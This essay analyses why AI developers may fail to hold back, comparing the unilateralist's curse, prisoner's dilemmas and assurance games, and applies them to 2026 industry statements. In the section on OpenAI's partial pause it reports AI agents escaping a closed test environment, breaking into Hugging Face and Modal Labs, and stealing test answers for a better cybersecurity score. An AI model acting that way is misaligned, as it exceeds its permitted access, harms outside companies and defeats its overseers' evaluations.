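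Companies and states may also differ in what they stand to lose. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster. If a firm considers nothing else and hopes to win about as much as it already has, its threshold in the forum post's model is 50%. A government that also counts its citizens' lives would have a much lower threshold. The same probability of catastrophe could then put two companies in a prisoner's dilemma and their governments in an assurance game.

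### Building trust or changing the payoffs

In the assurance game at 20%, A holds back if it is more than 44% sure that B will. Suppose it starts out 40% sure. Inspections that raised this to 60% would make holding back its best choice, even if nobody threatened to punish violations. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states would have little need to enforce such an agreement, because none would want to break it while the others complied.

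In the prisoner's dilemma at 5%, perfect inspections alone would not stop A from building, because it would gain 50 by doing so even if it were certain that B was holding back. To stop A, an agreement would have to cut the prize from 100 to less than about 47 or impose a penalty of more than 50. Monitoring still matters here because it makes punishment possible. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to be above 100.

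Monitoring can do harm if the prize stays the same. *Strategic Preemption* predicts that reliable monitoring would calm a race while both states were far from success, because neither would have to fear a surprise. Near the end, however, the state that was behind might see its rival about to succeed and rush out an unsafe system of its own. The paper recommends combining monitoring with a way to share the prize.

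Evidence about the danger could also change the game. If both states raised their estimate of the risk from 5% to 20%, the game would change from the first table to the second without any new penalty or reward. But as Abraham and colleagues point out, the assessment has to be common knowledge. If A puts the risk at 20% but believes that B still puts it at 5%, A expects B to build whatever A does, so A builds too.

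## How the three overlap and how to tell them apart

A state that builds a superintelligence because it wrongly believes its rival is about to build one fits all three explanations. It is racing, it has made an honest error, and its decision alone is enough to end everyone's restraint.

The three can overlap because they do not all describe the same thing. "Curse" and "race" describe why an actor goes ahead, while "weakest link" describes how separate choices combine, whatever the reasons behind them. Someone who has shown that restraint depended on every developer still has to find out why one of them went ahead.

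### One formula for several causes

Restraint under the unilateralist's curse follows the minimum rule, because it lasts only if every actor holds back. If each of *N* actors has a probability *p* of misjudging a harmful step badly enough to take it, all of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The same formula gives the chance that *N* unreliable partners all keep an agreement, if *p* is each partner's chance of breaking it. Five developers who each have a 15.9% chance of misjudging the danger will all hold back 42.2% of the time. The chance that none of the five fails is the same if they judge the danger perfectly but each have a 15.9% chance of giving in to a tempting prize, or of having their system stolen.

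We therefore can't tell what caused breaches by counting them. If restraint failed in 58 out of 100 similar cases, honest error, greed and poor security would each explain that equally well.

The number of developers that go ahead each time is a slightly better clue. If five developers make independent errors of this kind, 69% of failures involve only one of them, and all five almost never build together. In a race, once one developer starts, the others have a reason to follow. But all five might also build because they relied on the same flawed safety test, or because each took the others' haste as a sign that the system was worth having, like the cities with their wooden horses in Grace's comparison.

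Seeing how developers respond when another one arrives would also help distinguish a race from the curse. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a newcomer can make the others less careful, but in the basic model of the curse it doesn't affect how they behave.

### When one refusal blocks a good step

Bostrom and colleagues also discuss the reverse of the curse, "spoiler" cases in which any one actor can block a good step. Their first example is a Norse myth in which Hel, the goddess of the underworld, promises to release the god Baldr if everything in the world sheds a tear for him. Everything except one giantess does, so Baldr has to stay. Other examples are treaties that take effect only if every signatory ratifies them, and the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

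Bostrom and colleagues call cases where any one actor can veto a step "formally equivalent" to the original curse, with the sign reversed. Suppose a step has a true value of +1, five actors can each veto it, and their errors in estimating its value have a standard deviation of 1. Each actor has a 15.9% chance of wrongly thinking the step harmful, so there is a 57.8% chance that at least one vetoes it. If any of the five could take the step alone, the group would almost never fail to take it.

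If an agreement to hold back needs every developer, any one of them can spoil it by refusing to join. A developer that honestly underestimates the danger and refuses is then both spoiling a good step, the agreement, and taking a bad one, going ahead. These are two descriptions of the same mistake, and the probabilities are the same under either.

A rational altruist who can act alone should judge the step as if her estimate were the highest, like the scientist deciding whether to publish. If she has a veto instead, her choice matters only when everyone else is in favour, so she should judge the step as if her estimate were the lowest. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, the true value and the errors in the estimates are equally likely to be positive or negative and usually lie within about 1 of zero. An actor who can act alone should then do so only if her estimate is above 0.54 in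 a group of two, or above 1 in a group of four. By symmetry, an actor with a veto should use it only if her estimate is below −0.54 or −1 respectively.

Real vetoes are hard to classify. In 2011 the United States vetoed a draft resolution condemning Israeli settlements in Palestinian territory, on the grounds that it would hinder peace talks. Bostrom and colleagues think some vetoes reflect national interests and others reflect different estimates of the common good. Countries tend to defend both kinds by appealing to the common good, so their stated reasons are not much help in telling the two apart.

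### Three tests of motive

One way to find out why an actor goes ahead is to ask what would make it stop. The table shows how an actor with a single motive would respond to three hypothetical changes if everything else stayed the same.

| Change | Honest error | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pools all their evidence | Stops | Goes ahead | May still go ahead |
| Nobody cares who wins | Goes ahead | Stops | Stops |
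| All others are certain to hold back | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Stops |

Pooling evidence reduces honest error because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. In the earlier example of five actors and a step worth −1, the chance of a harmful mistake falls from 57.8% to 1.3% if they act on their average estimate.

In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, nobody has misjudged anything. In the earlier example with a 5% risk, each state correctly expects to gain 50 by building alone. In an assurance game, two states can agree completely about the danger and still not know what the other will do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a case where a shared catastrophe cancels out of each competitor's decision, and contrasts it with ordinary pollution, where the polluter ignores the harm because it falls on other people. The paper also cites Growiec and Prettner, who found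 that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient and so less willing to invest in reducing it.

The test is about ideal pooling of information, which real discussions may not achieve. Bostrom and colleagues note that people often still disagree after sharing every fact that is easy to communicate, and that sharing the facts can itself be the dangerous step. Two developers who still disagree after long talks may therefore both be honest. Pooling would also fail to correct a mistake that everyone shares.

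Indifference to who wins removes the reason to race. In the Armstrong model, every team chooses complete safety when enmity is zero. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models a prize that the winner takes from the loser, so if nobody cares who wins, there is no prize and any risk is a reason to hold back. Indifference doesn't reduce the unilateralist's curse, because Bostrom and colleagues already assume that a step has the same value whoever takes it. Altruists aren't always indifferent, since an altruist who expects a rival to misuse a powerful system may care a great deal about who builds it first.

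A guarantee that the others will hold back removes the fear that drives actors to go ahead in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, an actor still gains by going ahead when the others hold back, so the guarantee doesn't remove the incentive. It also wouldn't stop an actor that wrongly thought the step was worth taking, as in the unilateralist's curse. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, nineteen nations decide against cooling the planet and the twentieth does it anyway.

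For this test, the guarantee has to come from something like a law or a technical lock. If the others held back because of their own judgement of the danger, their restraint would also be evidence about the danger.

These distinctions help with a dispute about AI laboratories. In a comment on *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025), an essay in favour of restraint, Matthew Barnett argues that the appearance of a race is "epistemic, not game-theoretic". He thinks the laboratories simply have different views about the risks and benefits. His two main reasons are that extinction would kill the developers along with everyone else, and that the main benefits, such as higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would reach everyone and not just the winner.

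The first reason does not distinguish error from a race, because both states in the prisoner's dilemma lose 900 in a catastrophe and both still build. The second reason is the important one, because it implies that developers have little cause to care who wins. That may be true of medicine, but it is less convincing for a company that would lose its customers to the winner, or for a state that fears what a rival would do with the technology.

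Barnett's own explanation also involves more than error. He says developers disagree about how sharply the risk rises as AI becomes more capable and about how much economic growth matters. Pooling evidence could settle the first disagreement but not necessarily the second, which is partly about values.

### How much danger is left?

Whether restraint is a weakest-link problem depends on how much of the danger remains if all but one of the actors hold back, which none of the three tests can show. If four of five developers hold back and the five systems fail independently, 22% of the combined risk remains when each system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and 90% remains when each has a 90% chance. If all five systems share the same flaw, all of the risk remains.

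The answer is the same whether the fifth developer is greedy, frightened or mistaken. It determines how much the other four achieve by stopping, and so how much effort they should put into persuading the fifth.

### One optimist among five

Developers may misjudge the danger and compete at the same time. In the forum post's model, if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a state that is sure its rival will hold back builds only if it thinks the probability of catastrophe is below 10%. Suppose the same threshold applies to five developers and the true risk is 20%. If they all knew this, they would all see an assurance game. But suppose their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points.

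An estimate falls below the switch point if it is more than 10 points (1.25 standard deviations) too low, which happens 10.6% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five developers makes an error this large is 1 − 0.894⁵, or 43%. A developer that makes this error thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma rather than an assurance game, and would build even if it were certain that the others would not. The chance would be only 3% if the standard deviation were 4 points, and 68% if it were 12 points.

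The rest may then build for a different reason. Suppose each developer can predict how often the others will go ahead but does not know what evidence they have. Each is only 64% sure that none of the other four will build, so it has to consider the danger of being beaten. Say the winner gains 100, each loser loses 100, everyone loses 900 in a catastrophe, and all those who build are equally likely to win. The danger of being beaten then raises the risk of catastrophe below which building looks worthwhile from 10% to 14.5%.

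About a quarter of estimates are that low. Once the developers expect a quarter of them to build, the limit rises to 24%, and 69% of estimates are below that. After one more round of this reasoning, almost everyone builds, including developers that estimated the risk correctly. If the standard deviation is 4 points instead of 8, the same process stops almost immediately, and the chance that anyone builds stays at about 4%.

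In this example, the occasional large error starts a race that accurate estimates would have prevented. If asked why they built, the most optimistic of the developers would say the danger was small, and the others would say they had to keep up.

The tests also give a mixed result here. If the five pooled their evidence, their average estimate would fall below 10% only 0.3% of the time, so the optimist would almost certainly stop. But it would also stop if nobody cared who won, because it was building for the prize. No column of the table has that combination, since this developer needed both an error and a prize to build. The others behave as in an assurance game. They would stop if nobody cared who won, or if they had a guarantee, but if they only pooled their evidence, they would still have to trust one another.

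As in the two-state version, the less a developer trusts its rivals, the greater it must think the danger is before it will hold back. Carl Shulman makes a similar point about governments in the discussion of Sharpe's essay. He thinks the American and Chinese governments could stop their own companies from racing recklessly, but would need to be much more convinced of the danger if they also faced foreign competition.

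The spread of building from one developer to the rest depends on the assumption that only the first system matters. If every system could independently cause a disaster, a developer that put the risk at 20% would do best to hold back even after another had started. The forum post calls this a Harmony game. One optimist would then probably build alone, which is still bad if the chance of catastrophe is 20%.

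### Rotblat and the atomic bomb

Bostrom and colleagues' possible examples of the unilateralist's curse include Joseph Rotblat's decision in 1939 to tell his colleagues that an atomic bomb might be possible. Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had found that splitting uranium released extra neutrons, which could make a chain reaction possible. He first meant to keep this to himself, but changed his mind when war broke out. Bostrom and colleagues say that his decision set off Britain's bomb project, and that other scientists had probably noticed the same thing and may also have kept quiet.

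Rotblat gave his reasons in 1989 in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*. The possibility of a bomb occurred to him in March 1939, but he did not want to work on it. In August he asked his old professor in Poland, Ludwik Wertenstein, for advice. Wertenstein found nothing wrong with his rough calculations, but said that Rotblat had to make the decision himself and that he, Wertenstein, would not do the work. After Germany overran Poland, Rotblat took his plan to James Chadwick, who led the Liverpool physics department where he worked. He said that fear of a German bomb was his only reason, and that he hoped a British bomb would deter Germany from using its own.

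This fits the curse because Rotblat was trying to act for the common good and later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. But his mistake was about what a rival was doing. He wanted Britain to have a bomb only if Germany was going to have one, which is how a player in an assurance game would feel.

In October 1944, while Rotblat was working on the bomb at Los Alamos, Chadwick told him that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans were not working on one. Rotblat decided to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The news was both better evidence and an assurance about the rival, so his reaction does not separate the first test from the third. If better evidence had instead confirmed his fears, he would presumably have stayed. He also would not have started if he had not cared which country got the bomb first. Honest error therefore mattered only because it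 made him believe he was in a race.

Errors of this kind are easy to make about AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles, and that estimates of what it can do are often wrong. Two countries may therefore reach different conclusions about which is ahead. They also think China does not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American who supports racing only out of fear that China will get there first is in much the same position as Rotblat.

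The end of the German threat affected people at Los Alamos differently. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay Rotblat wrote about forty years later, lists the reasons other scientists gave for staying. Many wanted to see whether the theory worked. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some were afraid of damaging their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists had no moral doubts and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

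He also recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had said over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. If Groves meant it, news about Germany would not have reassured him, because he had another rival in mind. The tests have to be applied to each decision-maker separately, since people may work on the same project for different reasons.

Rotblat's memories should be treated with some caution because he recorded them decades later. His biographer, Brown (2025), says in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* that the circumstances of his departure were far more complicated than the essay suggests, though no less noble. Rotblat's silence would probably not have prevented the British project, because two other physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, independently began working on the same idea.

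### Geoengineering and the free driver

In Bostrom and colleagues' example of twenty nations, the one that cools the planet has made an honest mistake about the common good. But a country might also cool the planet because it would benefit while others suffered. The economist Martin Weitzman analysed that possibility in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015) and called such a country a "free driver".

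Aircraft could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Weitzman cites an estimated cost of about $8 billion a year, which a determined country with a medium-sized economy could afford by itself. This is free driving, which produces too much of something that most countries may not want. He contrasts it with cutting greenhouse gas emissions, which is expensive, so each country prefers to leave it to the others. Because of this free riding, emissions are cut too little.

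In Weitzman's model, each country has its own preferred amount of cooling. Any country can add more at no cost to itself, and nobody can easily undo it, so the country that wants the most cooling sets the amount for the whole world. The maximum rule applies here, as in the curse, but to preferences instead of estimates.

Weitzman calls too much cooling a "type-I error" and too little a "type-II error", which can hide this difference. By "error" he means that the world has ended up with more or less cooling than a particular country wants, not that anyone has miscalculated.

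Suppose five countries with equal populations want 0, 1, 2, 3 and 8 units of cooling. If each acts for itself, the world gets 8 units. Weitzman suggests, somewhat arbitrarily, weighting each unit of excess cooling at 0.75 and each unit of shortfall at 0.25, which makes excess three times as bad. The total loss is then 19.5 at 8 units, 3.5 with no cooling, and 3.25 at 1 unit, which is the best amount.

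Requiring a three-quarters majority for any increase would produce that best amount. Four of the five countries would support going from 0 to 1, but only three would support going from 1 to 2. This result depends on Weitzman's assumption, which he admits is strong, that every country gives the same relative weight to too much and too little cooling.

None of the three changes in the table would stop a free driver. A country facing deadly heat may know exactly what the cooling would do to others, so pooling evidence would not change its mind. It already doesn't care who sprays the particles, because the effect is the same. If the others are certain to hold back, it has more reason to spray them itself.

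An outsider who saw nineteen countries hold back and one go ahead could not tell which model applied. If the country acted out of honest error, it could be any of the twenty, and it would regret its decision once it saw the results. If it acted because its interests differed, it would probably be one of the countries that warming had hit hardest, and it would be satisfied with its decision. Both causes could also apply, since a government under strong pressure to act may be too ready to believe that the side effects will be mild.

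Asking the country to accept a binding vote beforehand would be more revealing. An altruistic country that knows its estimate might be wrong has good reason to agree, because the group's judgement is usually better than its own. But the country that wants the most cooling would only lose by agreeing, since without a vote it gets exactly what it wants. Weitzman says he has no good answer to why such a country would join.

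## Which structures the AI industry of 2025 and 2026 shows

During 2026 many of the people in charge of AI companies explained publicly why they were not slowing down and what might change their minds. Their statements most strongly support the view that developers are in a race, and give some support to the view that a pause would need every leading developer. Developers do disagree about the danger, but this doesn't explain why some of the most worried people are building the systems they worry about. Nearly all of the evidence comes from people who benefit if others believe them. Nobody can run the three tests of motive on a real developer, and no AI company has had to accept or refuse a binding vote on whether to build its next system.

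### Would they slow down if others did?

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both said they would slow down if others did. In an essay that month, Amodei wrote that AI could earn trillions of dollars a year and is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very hard to restrain (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He also predicted that competition would make it increasingly difficult for companies to concentrate on the danger of AI systems acting on their own (quoted by Lockwood). He thought only legislation could solve this.

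Anthropic made a more detailed conditional offer on 4 June in *When AI builds itself*, a post by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm, the Anthropic Institute. They expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and thought that an effective slowdown would probably be a good thing. One company could pause alone immediately, they wrote, but this would mainly change who was in front. They reported that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May, and warned that AI systems might eventually design their own successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. Quartz (2026) reported that Clark, speaking to CNN, compared his position to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake.

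If a developer were certain that the others would hold back, it would hold back too in an assurance game but go ahead in a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic says it would probably hold back. This is an expectation rather than a promise, and it doesn't require Anthropic to give anything up until someone finds a way to verify a pause.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of several competing AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

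The signatories say that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that this is not guaranteed. The leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. The signatories find it hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, but see a real risk that AI will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Industry, government and society may therefore need the option of taking more time to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. But every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and the world lacks the tools to control the pace of the whole field. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, building on existing work to monitor the release of new models.

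The signatories do not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that many of those he had spoken to did not want a pause, but wanted to be able to have one later with a third party's support (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement does not specify what the tools would be or what should trigger their use.

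A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) made that day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter of them anonymous. By 2 August there were 1,324 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories included Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. In thezvi's view, the one conspicuous absence was SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

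According to an early count quoted in the same blog post, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had about a fifth of the three companies' combined staff but provided half of their signatures. The statement shows that many senior people at rival companies agree, but it is weak evidence about the other 96% of employees, who may have disagreed, been indifferent or never considered signing.

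Anthropic endorsed the statement. OpenAI said that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to control its pace, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording. The companies' involvement makes the statement better evidence of what they are willing to say in public and weaker evidence of what their employees think independently.

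Some critics thought the statement was too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, compared its opening sentence to engineers announcing that a bridge could greatly improve commutes, though this was not guaranteed, while experts were arguing about how likely the bridge was to collapse. He would have asked for an option to stop before automated research got out of control, but he still welcomed the statement as progress. Mowshowitz agreed with Soares's stronger wording but thought many signatories would not have signed if the statement had included the word "stop".

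Others suspected a commercial motive. Established companies can benefit from rules that are too expensive for newcomers to follow, and may shape rules for that purpose, which is known as *regulatory capture*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought this accusation. The signatories asked only for tools, so their request would not by itself protect any company from competition. Whether it eventually did would depend on who controlled the tools and which developers the tools were used to restrain.

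Another objection is that the companies could stop. The statement's wording allows for this, since a company under pressure not to slow down may still be able to. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, wrote that no individual actor was *willing* to stop alone. Favaro and Clark had already said that one company could pause immediately, but they argued that it would fall behind and achieve little. The prospect of falling behind is evidence of a race, while whether a pause would achieve little depends on how dangerous the remaining developers would be.

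Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the statement, apparently did not think competition was a good enough excuse. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that he resigned in September, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were gambling with people's lives.

### From preparing to slow down to slowing down

By September some leaders wanted more than preparation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote on 6 September that no laboratory understood how to align and monitor its systems well enough to keep scaling them at full speed for much longer. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) said OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry established shared safety standards.

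Pachocki also said that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier. But he stressed that he did not think greatly accelerating AI research, especially in the short term, was the right choice for researchers collectively. This is some of the clearest evidence of a collective-action problem, because OpenAI was helping to bring about an acceleration that its own chief scientist thought the field as a whole should avoid.

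It does not follow that OpenAI would keep going if its rivals stopped. Pachocki's strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly was that people would need them to defend against other dangerous AI. That argument would be weaker if nobody else were building such systems, though existing models could still do harm.

Amodei called for a slowdown six days later. In his September essay, he argues that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom" and that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety measures can keep up. He also warned that large groups of AI agents might escape human control and seize the internet, possibly within six months, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*. Leaders of some other large AI companies then supported the call, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call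 for a slowdown in new developments*.

In June, Amodei had proposed weaker measures in *Policy on the AI Exponential*: compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block unsafe ones. He thought stricter measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, but did not want to get ahead of the evidence. The first reason he gave for changing his mind was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. His estimate of the danger therefore affected what he was willing to propose, which would be surprising if competition alone determined his views.

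His company's own commitments were much smaller than the change he wanted from the industry. The September plan had three steps, and Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, points out that only one was a commitment, to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. The other two were requests to everyone else. In November Anthropic also committed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable.

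In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a wait of at most two weeks per model generation hopelessly inadequate. Even if six more generations each had to wait, the total delay would be at most 12 weeks. A company that thinks the danger is urgent but accepts only a very small disadvantage is behaving as expected in a race. It might also think that two weeks is a useful experiment and that a longer delay would do more harm than good.

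### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

Shortly after the employees' statement appeared, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called the situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma". Axios explained that AI might be safer if everyone slowed down together, but a lab or country that slowed down alone would risk losing.

That is also true of an assurance game. The label is right only if a company would keep going even if all its rivals stopped, and Axios gives no reason to think it would.

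Most of the public statements don't say what a country should do if its rival verifiably stopped. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for example, said in September that the United States could not pause because China would not, and that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead. He expects China to race and is very afraid of losing, so racing makes sense in either game.

His fear does make an agreement harder. Even in an assurance game, the worse a state thinks losing would be, the more certain it must be that its rival will hold back.

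The few leaders who discussed what they would do if others stopped answered as players in an assurance game would. But Favaro and Clark also wrote that the incentive to "defect quietly" from a pause would be "enormous", since whoever continued could take the lead. That sounds like a prisoner's dilemma. The incentive is still compatible with their willingness to join a verified pause, because the payoff from cheating depends on how soon others notice, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

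In 2026 AI companies could not see each other's progress well. Favaro and Clark thought training runs were far easier to hide than missile silos. Axios's label therefore fits an unverified pause much better than a verified one. If the leaders meant what they said, better monitoring could change the game they are in.

AI developers also have more options than building or stopping. In the November follow-up to his essay, Amodei wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the benefits are large. He thought it was possible to build AI safely, and said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes this passage and disagrees with it. Amodei seems to prefer a joint slowdown to a race but not to want a complete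 stop, even though Anthropic had said in June that having the option of a temporary pause would be good. Models of pacing therefore describe his position better than a game with only two choices.

### OpenAI stops some of its work

A week before the employees published their statement, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. To get a better score on a cybersecurity test, the agents stole the answers from Hugging Face. According to Nolan, they ran on a newly released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a more capable research prototype.

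Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. A later Axios report said the company had paused only parts of its work on frontier models. OpenAI also said it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype, which it had never intended to release, and restricted researchers' access to it. On 3 September, about six weeks after disclosing the breach, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which made major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity.

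So one company stopped some of its work without waiting for promises from its rivals, which contradicts the strongest version of the claim that no laboratory can slow down alone. Either competition was less intense than the leaders suggested, or the danger was obvious enough to outweigh the competitive pressure.

But OpenAI had good selfish reasons to pause. A developer whose agents attack other companies may face lawsuits and lose customers, and the agents might also damage its own systems. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would also stop to repair something that was hurting it, just as a racing driver with a burst tyre makes a pit stop without wanting the other drivers to slow down.

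OpenAI may also have been following its own safety policy. Several outside experts told Fortune that the episode might have reached the policy's "critical" risk level, at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. OpenAI has not confirmed that the episode reached that level. If the experts are right, the case shows that a promise made in advance can hold under competitive pressure, at least for a while.

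This pause is weak evidence about whether a company could sustain a year-long one. It covered only some of OpenAI's work, and the company released a more powerful model soon afterwards. It was also too brief to show how rivals would respond. In a race, they might speed up to take advantage of a longer pause, while in an assurance game they might join it if they could verify it.

The breach is stronger evidence that a developer can be a weak link without wanting to be. OpenAI had put its agents in a closed environment, but the containment failed. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. OpenAI was already trying to contain the agents, so a promise to be careful would not have prevented the breach.

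### How much is honest disagreement?

People in the industry publish very different estimates of the danger. Amodei puts the risk at 10% or more, while Altman has said only that it is not zero. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%. Soares describes a much wider disagreement, between experts who put the chance that AI will destroy civilisation at 2% to 20% and others who put it above 90%.

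The unilateralist's curse can arise when actors disagree this much about the danger. But in the curse, the actor that sees the least danger goes ahead, and Anthropic is among the leading developers even though its chief executive and some of its senior researchers give high estimates of the danger. Hubinger said the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. If optimism alone explained who builds AI, we would expect Anthropic to hold back.

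These estimates don't settle the matter, because they cover AI built by anyone. Someone could think that AI in general is very dangerous and that one company makes it less so. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is compatible with this view. It argues that the risk depends heavily on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster.

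He is surely right that care makes a difference, but believing this makes it easier for every developer to justify going ahead. Suppose two developers each believe their own system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other developer's has a 20% chance. At most one of them can be right. With the payoffs from *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, 100 for winning and −900 for a catastrophe, each expects to gain 50 by building alone, so each builds even if it is sure that the other will not. If both accepted the average of 12.5%, each would expect to lose 25 by building alone, and they would be in an assurance game. Overconfidence in their own safeguards can therefore give two worried developers the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma. Pessimists about AI can make this honest mistake as easily as optimists.

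The events of 2026 offer a rough test of how much disagreement matters. After the breach in July, developers had the same alarming evidence, and leaders of rival companies began to describe the danger in similar terms. If they had been building mainly because they disagreed, some of them would probably have stopped. Instead, OpenAI released its most capable model yet in September, and Anthropic's leaders kept asking for an industry-wide slowdown. But the leaders had agreed mostly about systems that did not exist yet, so continuing to build for the moment was consistent with what they said. Pachocki also described Astra as significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol.

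Companies also disagree about which steps are dangerous. Four days before "Pacing the Frontier", Microsoft and other companies published an open letter in favour of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Willison lists Nvidia and Amazon among its 235 signatories. The signatories argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and keeps outsiders from finding flaws. OpenAI later signed the letter and also supported the employees' statement. Anthropic did not sign the letter, and Amodei repeated his concern that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

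Releasing a model's weights is closer to the unilateralist's curse. One company can do it without anyone else's consent, and it cannot take back the copies that others have downloaded. If releasing a particular model were a mistake, the most optimistic developer would decide for everyone. Companies may estimate the effects of a release honestly, but many also have commercial reasons to prefer open or closed models.

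### Does a pause need everyone?

Favaro and Clark wrote that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. They worried that a partial slowdown might only let the least cautious developers catch up. Experts told Fortune something similar about companies acting alone.

These statements give moderate support to the weakest-link explanation. They show that informed people think a pause by one developer would achieve little, but mostly because others would take the lead. A weakest-link problem also requires that a single remaining developer be able to cause the catastrophe. Amodei's warning about rogue agents on the internet would fit, because the harm would not stay with the company that built them. The breach of Hugging Face also fits, on a much smaller scale.

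However, Favaro and Clark want only developers "at or near the frontier" to stop. One view in the discussion of the employees' statement is that the United States and China would be enough to begin with, since many countries would follow them. That would be a weakest-link problem with two links, which is much easier to solve than one with twenty. But it may become harder over time because, as Axios notes, open-weight models are closing the gap with the leaders.

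Who has to take part also depends on how long the pause must last. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so China would probably have to agree. He reads Amodei as believing that a slowdown within the United States could be enough. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months. If safety work needed one extra year, American companies might be able to take it without China, but they could not take ten. Whether China's cooperation is essential therefore depends on how hard alignment is, a technical question on which people disagree.

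### Why stated motives are weak evidence

A company that says competition forces it to build can keep its profits while blaming its rivals for the danger. It can also ask the government to restrain the whole industry, which hurts its business less than restraining itself alone. Its explanation may be true, but the company would have reason to give it even if it were false.

A developer's offer to slow down if others also slow down has a similar weakness. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game described at the beginning, a developer is better off if the other holds back, whether or not it holds back itself. A developer that planned to cheat would therefore have as much reason to make the offer as one that meant it.

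The share offering that Anthropic was preparing in 2026 could have given the company reasons both to avoid a pause and to call for one. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Favaro and Clark's post came only days after the company had reportedly filed for an offering at a valuation close to $1 trillion. Fortune (2026) also remarked on the timing. Shareholders who expect fast growth would press a company not to pause, so the offering is evidence of a race. But a company that says its technology is powerful enough to need a global brake may also impress investors, particularly if no such brake exists and the company can keep growing. The timing alone cannot show which effect was stronger, or whether the offering influenced the post at all.

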